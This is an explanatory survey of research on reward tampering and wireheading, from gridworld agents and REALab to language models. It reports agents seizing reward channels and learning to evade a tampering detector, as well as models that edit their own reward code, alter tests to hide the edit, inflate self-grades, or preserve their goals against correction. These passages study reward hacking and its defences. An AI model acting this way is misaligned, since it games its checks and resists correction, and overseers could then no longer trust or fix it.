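A talk by Everitt (2016), also called *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, applied the condition to a simpler form of "cake or death". The agent can bake a cake, kill a person, or kill a person and fix its reward at 1. It again gives each utility function a probability of 0.5. Without the consistency condition, the agent expects a reward of 0.5 from either baking or killing, and 1 from killing with a fixed reward. It chooses the last option, receives 1, and concludes that killing was right. The condition rules this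 out because the agent is certain to receive 1, but the probability that the action's true utility is 1 is 0.5.

However, the constrained agent is indifferent between baking and killing, so it chooses arbitrarily. If it kills and receives 0, it learns that people preferred cake. The condition stops the agent from faking evidence but doesn't make it cautious while it is uncertain.

The constraint works better when the agent's initial beliefs favour the true function. In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to the true function, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a false one, under which losing is worth 1. Both functions value a neutral position at 0. An unconstrained agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, which makes the false function look certain. For the constrained agent, losing is worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral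 position.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy simulation with five inner states and a sensor that could work properly, reverse the sign of the reward, or stick at −3 or 3. A reward maximiser always chose a sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent chose only among consistent actions, which under most settings were exactly the actions that left the sensor working.

The proof covers only one action followed by one reward, and the condition removes the incentive to tamper without making tampering impossible. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies the condition in any state that every candidate function values at 0. The designers also need a starting C that agrees with B wherever the sensors work. In the simulation, Everitt and Hutter calculated C from two states they knew were free of tampering, but how to find a suitable C in general remained an open question. Even with a suitable C, Everitt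 noted, the condition might permit an agent to drug people into permanent happiness if the agent was already fairly certain that such states had high utility.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

By the late 2010s researchers had proposed several remedies, but it was often unclear what each one guaranteed and under what assumptions. Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna used causal influence diagrams to compare them in a paper first released in 2019 and revised in 2021.

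A causal influence diagram is a picture of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one item to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

The diagram shows what an agent might have a reason to influence. Start at a decision and follow the arrows forward. If no route passes through an item on its way to a diamond, influencing that item cannot be a means of getting reward. In the diagram for a standard agent, two of the routes from the first action A₁ to the next reward R₂ are:

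A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

On the upper route, which the designers want the agent to take, the action changes the state of the world, S₂, and the new state produces a reward. On the lower route, the action changes the reward function, Θ₂, so that it gives a higher reward. Current-reward-function optimisation removes the lower route by calculating every reward with Θ₁, the reward function in place before the agent acted.

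If an item can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain from influencing it only by making it more informative. For example, if a fuel gauge's reading matters only because the driver acts on it, the driver has a reason to clean the glass but not to paint a needle pointing to "full".

An arrow means only that one item can affect another, so the diagrams can rule out a reason to tamper but can't prove that there is one. *MONA* (2025) later applied the same path test to a training method that scores each action by its immediate result and an overseer's approval. An ordinary agent may have a reason to control all later states and rewards, but the *MONA* agent may have a reason to control only those of the current step.

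Removing an agent's reason to influence something does not guarantee that the agent will leave it alone. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that an agent can change the reward function as a side effect of successfully pursuing an objective. The paper therefore uses a broader definition of an incentive to influence.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues separate tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. Changing the function can mean rewriting its code or interfering with the human feedback that trains it. Some versions of Super Mario, for instance, have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code with a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score. Input tampering leaves the function intact but gives it false information. A self-driving car would do this if it exploited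 a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

Their main example of tampering with the function is a gridworld with one diamond, two rocks, a goal area and a user. The agent moves objects by pushing them. At each step it receives

Rₜ = θ(diamond) × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ(rock) × (rocks in the goal area)

Each θ is set to either −1 or 1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the correct settings are 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The grid starts with these reversed. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both settings. Two other tiles each flip one setting when the agent stands on them.

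The table shows how each of three kinds of agent would act under its best policy. The rewards are per step once the agent has finished, assuming that all three objects fit in the goal area.

| Agent | User and settings | Collects | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both to 1 | Diamond and rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Current reward function, plans for later changes of aim | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks | 2 | −2 |
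| Current reward function, ignores later changes of aim | Accepts correction, leaves the tiles alone | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

Only the agent with the lowest observed reward does what the user wants, so someone who compared the agents by observed reward would choose the wrong one.

Two of these agents score the future with their present reward function, yet they behave in opposite ways. The difference lies in how they predict their own later actions. The agent that plans for changes of aim knows that, if it meets the user, it will later gather the diamond, which its present function scores at −1. So it avoids the user. The diagram shows this as a route that runs through the agent's own next decision:

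A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that agents would tend to protect their goals for this reason.

The agent that ignores changes to its aim makes plans as if it would always follow its current reward function. It therefore expects meeting the user to make no difference, and doesn't try to avoid it. Once the user has corrected the settings, the agent plans with the new ones, so it may waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area before the correction and removing them afterwards.

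This agent doesn't seek correction. In the grid, it starts with a wall to its right and the user just below, so the direct route to the rocks crosses the user's tile. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, had earlier expressed the difference as two predictions. One agent predicts what will happen if it adopts policy π now, given that something may change the policy later, while the other predicts what will happen if it follows π forever. The second prediction is simpler because the agent need not forecast its future reward functions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some common learning algorithms may ignore or allow for later changes without anyone intending it. Q-learning may naturally ignore them, while some variants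 of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, may naturally allow for them.

Which agent is better depends on whether the reward function is right, because an agent that guards the function against accidents will also resist people trying to fix a wrong one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a 2016 paper by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter as proving that self-modification is harmless when an agent evaluates the future with its current utility function. "Harmless" here means that the agent keeps its original goal, which is the problem in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. The 2016 paper also found that an agent unaware of the effects of self-modification might change itself through indifference.

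### Three assumptions about the reward function

The guarantees for these agents depend on assumptions that appear in the diagrams as missing arrows. Everitt and colleagues think these assumptions would be easy to overlook without the diagrams.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read it, the agent might change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate, because their response would help it achieve its current aim.

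The reward function must also give no information about how the world works. Otherwise, an agent that plans for later changes to its reward function might alter it just to learn something useful from the user's reaction. An agent that ignores later changes does not need this assumption, because it plans as if it will never see its future reward functions.

Finally, the reward function must be state-based, meaning that it scores the state of the world regardless of which reward function is in place at the time. If it gave points for being replaced by a function that gives higher rewards, the agent would again have an incentive to tamper, even if it applied only its present function.

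If all three assumptions hold, an agent that plans for changes to its reward function can have no reason to influence it except to preserve it, while an agent that ignores such changes has no reason to influence it at all. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions may not hold fully in practice, and recommend judging case by case how far they fail.

### Learning that the agent cannot steer

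An agent that does not anticipate corrections to its reward function cannot prepare for them, so it may destroy something that will have value under the corrected function. A better agent would expect to learn more about its task and plan accordingly, but it might then try to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* explains that when an agent maximises a reward function it is still learning, human feedback becomes a target of optimisation, so the agent can gain by manipulating the person who gives the feedback.

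A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it expects to learn. One way to achieve this is direct learning, in which the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it cannot see or alter, and treats what the user says or does as evidence about that function. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that the user wants diamonds, and collects the diamond. It would ignore a source it knew to be unreliable.

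Under assumptions like those above, a direct learner's only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. This is usually good, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could also get information by forcefully interrogating the user.

The greater difficulty is that the designers must specify how feedback relates to the intended reward function. The agent cannot learn this relation from data, because it never observes the intended rewards. A common assumption is that people act roughly rationally to get what they want, but this doesn't cover feedback the agent has tampered with. If the assumed relation is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

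The other method has the agent maximise a counterfactual reward function, which is the one the user would have installed if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. Suppose the safe policy in the grid is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds. It therefore collects the diamond, and avoiding the user would not change its aim.

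*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) illustrates the idea with a robot at a concert. The robot is supposed to give wristbands to people old enough to drink, and it later earns rewards for serving drinks to people with wristbands. A human checks only 1% of the visitors, so the robot gives everybody a wristband to serve more drinks. Under the counterfactual method, its reward for serving someone depends on whether that person would have a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

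The agent can estimate such a counterfactual from experience if the user's corrections have stable causes that work the same way under the safe policy. This requires less specification than direct learning. But a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy, such as one made because the agent has just broken something. Both methods can also require a lot of computation.

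Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns by an uninfluenceable method but ignores the possibility that somebody will change that method. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace it with a process that returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist. Another line of work, including *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), separates the collection of feedback from the actions that could corrupt it.

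### When the inputs are false

None of these methods by itself prevents input tampering. An agent can run its reward function on any input, but it cannot similarly query how that input relates to the world.

A second version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid shows the problem. The agent and its reward function see only four nearby tiles, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the goal area. The agent can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, as if taping a small picture to part of its camera lens, and the fake then moves with the agent. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. If it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear.

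When the agent and the reward function share a view, the agent has some reason not to fake that view, because doing so also hides information it may need. This reason no longer applies if the agent has its own separate camera.

One solution is to base reward on the whole history of actions and observations. In this grid, the agent could then be rewarded only for moving up once, right once and then stopping, which puts the diamond in the goal area. A reward function of this kind exists whenever some fixed policy reliably performs the task. But anyone who could write it could more easily program the policy directly, so a useful reward function has to reward success without the designer specifying in advance how the agent should achieve it.

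The more practical proposal develops Hibbard's idea. A planning agent summarises its history in a belief state, which may be a list of probabilities or the internal activity of a neural network. The reward function scores this belief state instead of the latest observation. If the agent fills its view with fake diamonds but still believes that the real diamond is outside the goal area, it gets no reward for the fakes.

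The meaning of a belief state depends on the predictive model that produces it. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). Ordinary training could switch a model from the first encoding to the second. If the reward function stayed the same, this would reverse the agent's aim even though the world hadn't changed. An agent that plans for changes of aim may therefore try to stop its own predictive model from changing, while an agent that ignores such changes has no reason to, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

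### Whether the reward function can read the agent's beliefs

The main objection to this proposal is that a reward defined on learned internal states works only as well as those states represent what the reward is meant to measure. A belief state can't contain information that is missing from the agent's history. Even when the history contains the information, training a model to predict observations encourages it to keep that information only if it helps predict something the agent might see. Suppose the cleaning robot's picture will stay in front of the camera forever. Knowing how much dirt lies behind it would not improve any prediction of what the camera will show, so the robot's model may stop tracking the dirt.

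The reward function also has to score belief states correctly. If it wrongly counts some of them as success, the agent can earn reward by getting into them. The agent would then be gaming its own belief state, much as the designers feared it would game its cameras and sensors.

Everitt and colleagues reply that an agent with no incentive to alter its predictive model will leave the relation between the world and its belief states stable, so the states are interpretable "at least in principle". This removes one source of trouble, but the designers still need a way to read the particular network, and further training can still change how it encodes its beliefs. Their more useful answer, to the problem of missing information, is that the reward function can give no reward until it is clear that the agent has finished the task. The agent then has a reason to produce observations that reveal the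 result, if such observations are possible. For example, a robot that gets no reward while a picture blocks its view has a reason to take the picture down.

The second rocks-and-diamonds grid suits this approach. The agent sees accurately at the start and can later clear the fakes, so remembering where the real diamond is helps it predict future observations. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a suitable belief-based reward function exists for the grid. They leave it to future experiments to test whether such functions are easier to design or train than history-based ones.

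Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning tries to avoid the interpretation problem. Its consistency condition uses only the probabilities that the agent gives to rewards, so nobody has to find the agent's beliefs about its sensors inside a neural network. But the candidate utility functions still have to refer to states of the world. If they include the function "utility is whatever the sensor reports", the observed rewards will never be evidence against it, whether or not the agent tampers. Everitt and Hutter hope that such functions will start with too little probability to matter.

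Accurate belief states would not correct a badly chosen goal either, such as a floor with no visible dirt.

Later work has tried to learn the standard of judgement from examples instead of writing a reward function over internal states. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) treats each piece of new experience as a proposed change to the agent. It uses the agent's current estimate of future reward to score the policies that would result from learning or not learning from that experience. The agent learns from the experience only if doing so doesn't lower the score. This reduced reward hacking in several gridworlds and in modified simulations of a robot arm and walking robots. The method needs initial data without hacking, so that the estimate reflects the intended behaviour. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected this data in versions where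 hacking was impossible.

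## Experiments in which an agent can alter its own reward, 2017 to 2026

Most simulated environments cannot be used to test whether an agent would tamper with its reward, because the agent's actions cannot affect the channel that delivers it. In 2017, researchers began to publish tests in which the agent's actions could affect that channel.

### The first gridworld tests

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested a Q-learning agent on a grid where one tile gave a false reward signal. Of the 25 tiles, up to four were goal tiles with a reward of 0.9, and most of the others gave 0.1. The corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. They ran the agent 100 times, for a million steps each time. Even with four goal tiles, it averaged an observed reward of 0.924 and a true reward of 0.009, because it found the corrupt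 tile and stayed there.

No agent can solve this problem without some assumption about where the errors are. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that gets full reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. If it also gets full reward for baking cakes, it cannot tell from the rewards alone which of the two is the error. They proved that if every pattern of errors is possible, any agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

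Their partial remedy was a "quantilising" agent, which picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold instead of going to the highest. With four goal tiles and a threshold of 0.8, this agent averaged a true reward of 0.765, and its observed reward was close to the Q-learner's. With only one goal tile, the same threshold gave a true reward of 0.049. The method works well only when genuine sources of high reward outnumber corrupt ones.

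*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an environment in which the agent can change what it sees. The agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent can water the plants by walking over them, or it can put a bucket over its head, which makes them all look watered. Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, both learned to use the bucket. They earned high reward but did badly on a hidden measure of how many plants were really watered.

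Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test may seem unfair, because the agent cannot tell whether the bucket is a trick or an ingenious solution, such as turning on a sprinkler. The agents behaved as their reward function specified, and the test shows that ordinary algorithms have no defence when that function rewards the wrong thing.

Another of their environments let the agent alter its own behaviour. A flask of whisky, worth 5 points, stands on the way to a gold coin worth 50. An agent that drinks the whisky then moves at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow, which uses a form of Q-learning, drank the whisky. When the researchers gave it the SARSA learning rule instead, it learned to walk around the flask. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards, so it does not account for the whisky's effect on the agent's later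 actions. This omission harms the agent here, but it also makes an agent accept correction in the rocks-and-diamonds grid.

The agents described above learned by trial and error, whereas Majha and colleagues tested planning agents that approximated AIXI, in grids between 7 and 20 tiles wide. In one version, stepping on a special tile replaced the reward signal with a number of about 10¹⁶. In others, the tile rewrote the reward function or filled the agent's observations with gold. Agents with too little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but they tampered consistently once they looked far enough ahead. Majha and colleagues don't report rates, and results with a reward as large as 10¹⁶ are weak evidence of what agents would do if tampering were only slightly better than doing the task.

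### Reward stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) puts the reward signal inside a three-dimensional simulated world. The reward that the agent reads is the distance between two blocks along one axis. The agent can push, throw or carry the blocks like any other object, and doing so changes its reward. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

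Uesato and colleagues trained agents in this world to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. The standard agent ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks to move them. It tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0. An agent with a secure reward channel earned 14.8.

The researchers also tried punishing tampering. They trained a neural network to detect it, subtracted a penalty from the reward, and ended the episode whenever the network estimated the probability of tampering to be above 50%. The detector caught every episode in which a separate, standard agent tampered. But an agent that trained against the detector eventually learned to evade it by turning back and forth between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector.

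### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues' own proposal changes which action the feedback is about. It starts with approval, in which a supervisor rates an action, taking its long-term consequences into account. The agent simply takes the action with the highest expected rating at each step, so it has no reason to walk across the room now to tamper later.

Agents trained on approval alone can still learn to tamper with their ratings in one way. If an action moves the blocks, the corrupted reading that follows counts as the rating for that action, so training reinforces the action. These agents collected apples as intended until their route passed near a block, and then they picked up the block.

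Decoupled approval prevents this by having the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. The supervisor's answer changes only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or to tamper. The supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to any rating the agent reads. In ordinary training, the agent reads 1 after working and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupling, a question about working gets the answer 1 if the agent is working at that moment and 11 if it is tampering, for an average of 6. A question about tampering gets 0 or 10, for an average of 5. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so the average for working is still higher by 1.

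For policy-gradient training, the general result is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)]

Here δ(s, k) is the true approval of action k in state s, c is the corruption caused by the action the agent actually took, and ∇log π(k | s) is the change in the network's weights that makes k more probable. This last term averages to zero over the agent's own choices of k, and c does not depend on k, so the contribution of c also averages to zero.

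The table gives the results on the apple task.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

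An episode counts as tampering if the reading ever differs from the true value by more than 10. The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, but 6% of its episodes still counted as tampering, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidents.

Most of these figures average only two training runs. The supervisor's ratings were reliable because it was a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge the long-term effects of actions that the agent never takes.

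The proof assumes that tampering shifts the ratings of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only their own rating. For instance, an assistant that talks its user into approving of persuasion would get a higher rating when it asks about persuasion, but not when it asks about other actions.

### Language models with access to their reward code

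Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), asked whether a language model that learns to game tasks in minor ways will later tamper with its reward. They trained models on a series of tasks that were easy to game. The early tasks rewarded flattering a user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the models a new task whose files included the code for calculating their own reward.

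A model trained on the whole series edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of these, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Retraining a model not to game the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

The rate is low, but the models had never practised editing a reward, so the gaming they had learned must have carried over to a new situation. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that the files were not used in training. The edits therefore brought the models no reward, and the experiment could not show how often they would tamper after learning that it increased their reward.

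### When a model's own grade is its reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, created a setting in which tampering increases an agent's reward. They began with a proof about an agent whose reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. In every situation, the agent can take a "wireheading action" that always produces an observed reward of 1. Every action that works on the task has an expected reward of at most r, where r is less than 1.

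With a discount factor of γ, choosing the wireheading action forever is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

No policy can do better, because no step can pay more than 1. An agent that instead works on the task for one step, and then does as well as possible, gets at most

r + γ/(1 − γ)

However far ahead the agent looks, the wireheading action is better than any task action by at least 1 − r, where r is the reward for the best task action. If r is 0.9, the agent loses at least 0.1 in reward by taking one task action instead of wireheading.

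The result is stronger than Ring and Orseau's threshold for using a delusion box because its assumptions are stronger. They are that the agent knows the wireheading action exists and can use it without penalty or risk. The proof describes the best policy under these conditions, but doesn't show that a learning agent would find it.

To see whether one would, Africa and Ting had two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer questions and grade their own answers. The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. An automatic measure called ROUGE scored the summaries by their overlap with a reference summary. Each model trained for 500 rounds by a policy-gradient method, under three conditions:

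- In the control condition, the model gave no grade, and its reward was the true score of its answer.
- In the "honest" condition, it graded itself, but the reward was still the true score.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, its own grade was its reward.

The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward.

The effect was largest in summarisation. When the grade set the reward, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Grade inflation (the average grade minus the average true score) was about 0.92, compared with about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward, so control over the reward accounts for about 0.37 of it. The rest may be only partly overconfidence, because a sensible summary can share few words with the reference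 and so score low.

Grade inflation in the selfgrade condition was only about 0.20 for film reviews. In the honest condition, grades for reviews and arithmetic were close to the true scores or below them. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to give itself high grades and still do the task.

In the selfgrade condition, the reward doesn't depend on the quality of the answer, so nothing in training encourages good summaries. The low summarisation scores therefore don't show that the models decided to stop trying. Policy-gradient training can also produce high grades without the models predicting reward, so the high grades aren't evidence that they expected one.

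Africa and Ting note that larger models might resist grade inflation or exploit it more subtly. They also warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because a good grade could still influence whether people deploy it.

### A reward that can pay only 0.75

One proposed safeguard is to limit how much an agent can gain from tampering. Metoyer tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), using a reward modelled on hunger and other drives. The agent has three needs, which it relieves by seeing new views, picking up an object and opening a door. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slowly. The agent's total drive D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the reward for relief is the amount by which D falls, and is negative if D rises.

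Adding up these rewards over an episode cancels everything except the first and last values:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

D can't be negative, so the total can't exceed 0.75. Metoyer then gave the agent an action that resets all three needs to zero. If the agent uses it at the start, it receives the full 0.75. Later resets also give reward, but each can only recover what the agent has lost since the previous reset as its needs regrew.

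The main task was DoorKey, a small grid where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal quickly gives a reward of nearly 1, on top of any reward for relief. Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, at two rates of need growth, with and without a common rescaling of the training signal. Each of the four combinations had 20 runs with the reset and 20 without. The agents learned to solve the task in 71 of the 80 runs without the reset, but in only 2 of the 80 with it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, they learned to do so in all 20 runs without the reset and none of the 20 with it.

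Solving the task would have earned these agents more, although the best policy also tampers once or twice before solving it. Metoyer found the shortest route to the goal in each of 200 DoorKey layouts, then added a reset at the start and sometimes another just before the goal. With later rewards discounted, these plans earned at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained agents earned about 0.7 on the same layouts, almost all of it relief.

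The agents' choices among the seven available actions remained close to random, so it would also be misleading to say that they had learned to tamper. In some settings, they pressed the reset less often than a random agent would. Depending on the setting, they picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in at most 17%. Nearly all of them reached the goal by chance early in training, but few learned to reach it reliably.

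Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that an agent acting at random presses the reset so often that its needs stay low and it collects nearly all of the 0.75. The relief is immediate and frequent, while the reward for reaching the goal is rare, so training gives the agent few examples of that reward to learn from.

The reset made the relief reward harmful instead of helpful. With the rescaling on and slow-growing needs, 11 of 20 runs succeeded without any relief reward, 20 of 20 with the relief reward and no reset, and only 1 of 20 with both.

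Metoyer then penalized the agent for each press in this setting. A penalty of 0.01 raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 3 out of 20, and penalties of 0.1 and 1 each raised it to 20. An agent acting at random for a full episode would press about 91 times. Its penalties would total about 0.9 at 0.01 per press, but about 9 at 0.1, far more than the relief could offset, so acting at random would no longer be comfortable. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed at a penalty of 0.1.

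Agents could also get stuck without the reset. When needs grew quickly, many runs ended with the agent repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. This relieved one need while the other two stayed high, so the agents' total reward for relief was negative. At one growth rate, 18 of 20 runs ended this way. The habit did not persist in KeyCorridor, and it disappeared from DoorKey when Metoyer turned the rescaling off.

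The study covers two small tasks and one learning algorithm. Metoyer did not vary how strongly PPO favours random behaviour, which could matter a great deal for agents that stayed nearly random. Metoyer calculated after the experiments that solving the task yields more reward, and this calculation assumes full knowledge of the layout, whereas the agents saw only part of it.

### Tampering as the best policy and as a failure to learn

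Africa and Ting's models and Metoyer's agents both collected reward while doing little of their task, but for different reasons. Under Africa and Ting's assumptions, tampering at every step earns the most reward. Metoyer's agents failed because PPO did not find the policy that earns the most reward in those grids, which is to solve the task.

A better learner should therefore help in Metoyer's case and make the problem worse in the other. Majha and colleagues' planning agents fit the second case, since they tampered more reliably when they looked further ahead. The standard agent in REALab probably fits it too, because it observed far more reward from carrying the blocks than it could have from apples.

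The effect of a penalty for tampering also differs. In Africa and Ting's proof, a penalty makes honest work the better choice only if it exceeds 1 − r, where r is the reward for the best honest work. If the best honest summary scores 0.20, the penalty must be more than 0.80 each time. A penalty of 0.1 or less was enough for Metoyer's agents, because solving the task already earned more reward than any amount of pressing. When tampering is the best policy, the remedy has to change what the agent maximises or cut its access to the reward.

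Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from the tampering rate alone. They also need to know how much observed reward the best policy that does not tamper would receive, which they can calculate for a small gridworld but rarely for a language model.

Both causes can also operate in the same set of tests. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of the 2017 gridworlds, without describing the goals or rewards. According to Metoyer's summary, reinforcement learning locked the models into strategies that earned high reward locally before they had discovered safer ones. Encouraging slightly more random behaviour had no effect, and encouraging much more made training unstable. But in one of the grids, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only while a supervisor is present. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns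 more reward than the safe route, so even a model that learned perfectly would take it.

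## Selecting outputs with a learned reward model, 2017 to 2026

The agents in these experiments had access to the mechanism that delivered their reward. Language models rarely do, but their reward often comes from a reward model, which rates some outputs too highly. Searching for the output with the highest predicted reward tends to find these overrated outputs, even when nothing can tamper with the reward model.

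### Training a reward model from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed a training method that language-model developers later adopted. They trained simulated robots and game-playing agents without giving them the tasks' reward functions. Instead, a person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. People were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

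A neural network, the reward model, then learned to predict rewards that would explain these choices. If its predicted rewards for the two clips add up to r₁ and r₂, its probability that the person will choose the first clip is

P = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

If two clips have equal totals, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. With a lead of 2, the penalty is 0.13 if the person chooses the higher-scoring clip and 2.13 if they choose the other. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total penalty. For a language model, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips.

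The agents learned from the predicted rewards while people kept comparing new clips. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score them, so it played the same rally over and over.

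The people making the comparisons can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A reward model could have predicted the evaluators' choices perfectly and still rewarded this trick. Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient methods, which reinforce whatever behavior has earned reward, so the robot could have learned the trick without predicting anyone's reaction.

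### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to use a finished reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model predicts a reward for each, and a short program returns the answer with the highest prediction:

y* = argmax r̂(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, n

Here x is the prompt, yᵢ is the i-th answer and r̂ is the predicted reward. This is the general selection rule with n candidate actions and a single step, so it needs no world model.

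In best-of-n, the selection program maximises predicted reward by design, so the question of whether training has produced a reward-maximiser does not arise. The language model that writes the answers stays unchanged and need not represent reward.

### Why the winner disappoints

Even if a reward model is unbiased, meaning that its errors for any given output average out to zero, the predicted reward of the highest-scoring output will be too high on average. This is because choosing the highest score favours outputs that the model has overrated as well as outputs that are good. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse in a paper on decision analysis, which ranks options such as investments by their estimated value.

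An online article, *Optimizer's curse*, quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration. Three options are each worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 on average. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler confirmed that this shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

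A language model's outputs usually differ in quality. Suppose each output's true value V and prediction error X are independent standard normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The predicted value U = V + X then has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The winner of 100 outputs therefore has an average predicted value of 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Since V and X have the same distribution, each accounts for half of their sum on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, here with both means at zero:

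E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)]

With equal variances, this is u/2, so the winner's expected true value is about 1.77. That is only half of what the reward model predicted, but much better than the 0 expected from a random choice. With a perfect reward model, the winner's expected true value would be 2.51.

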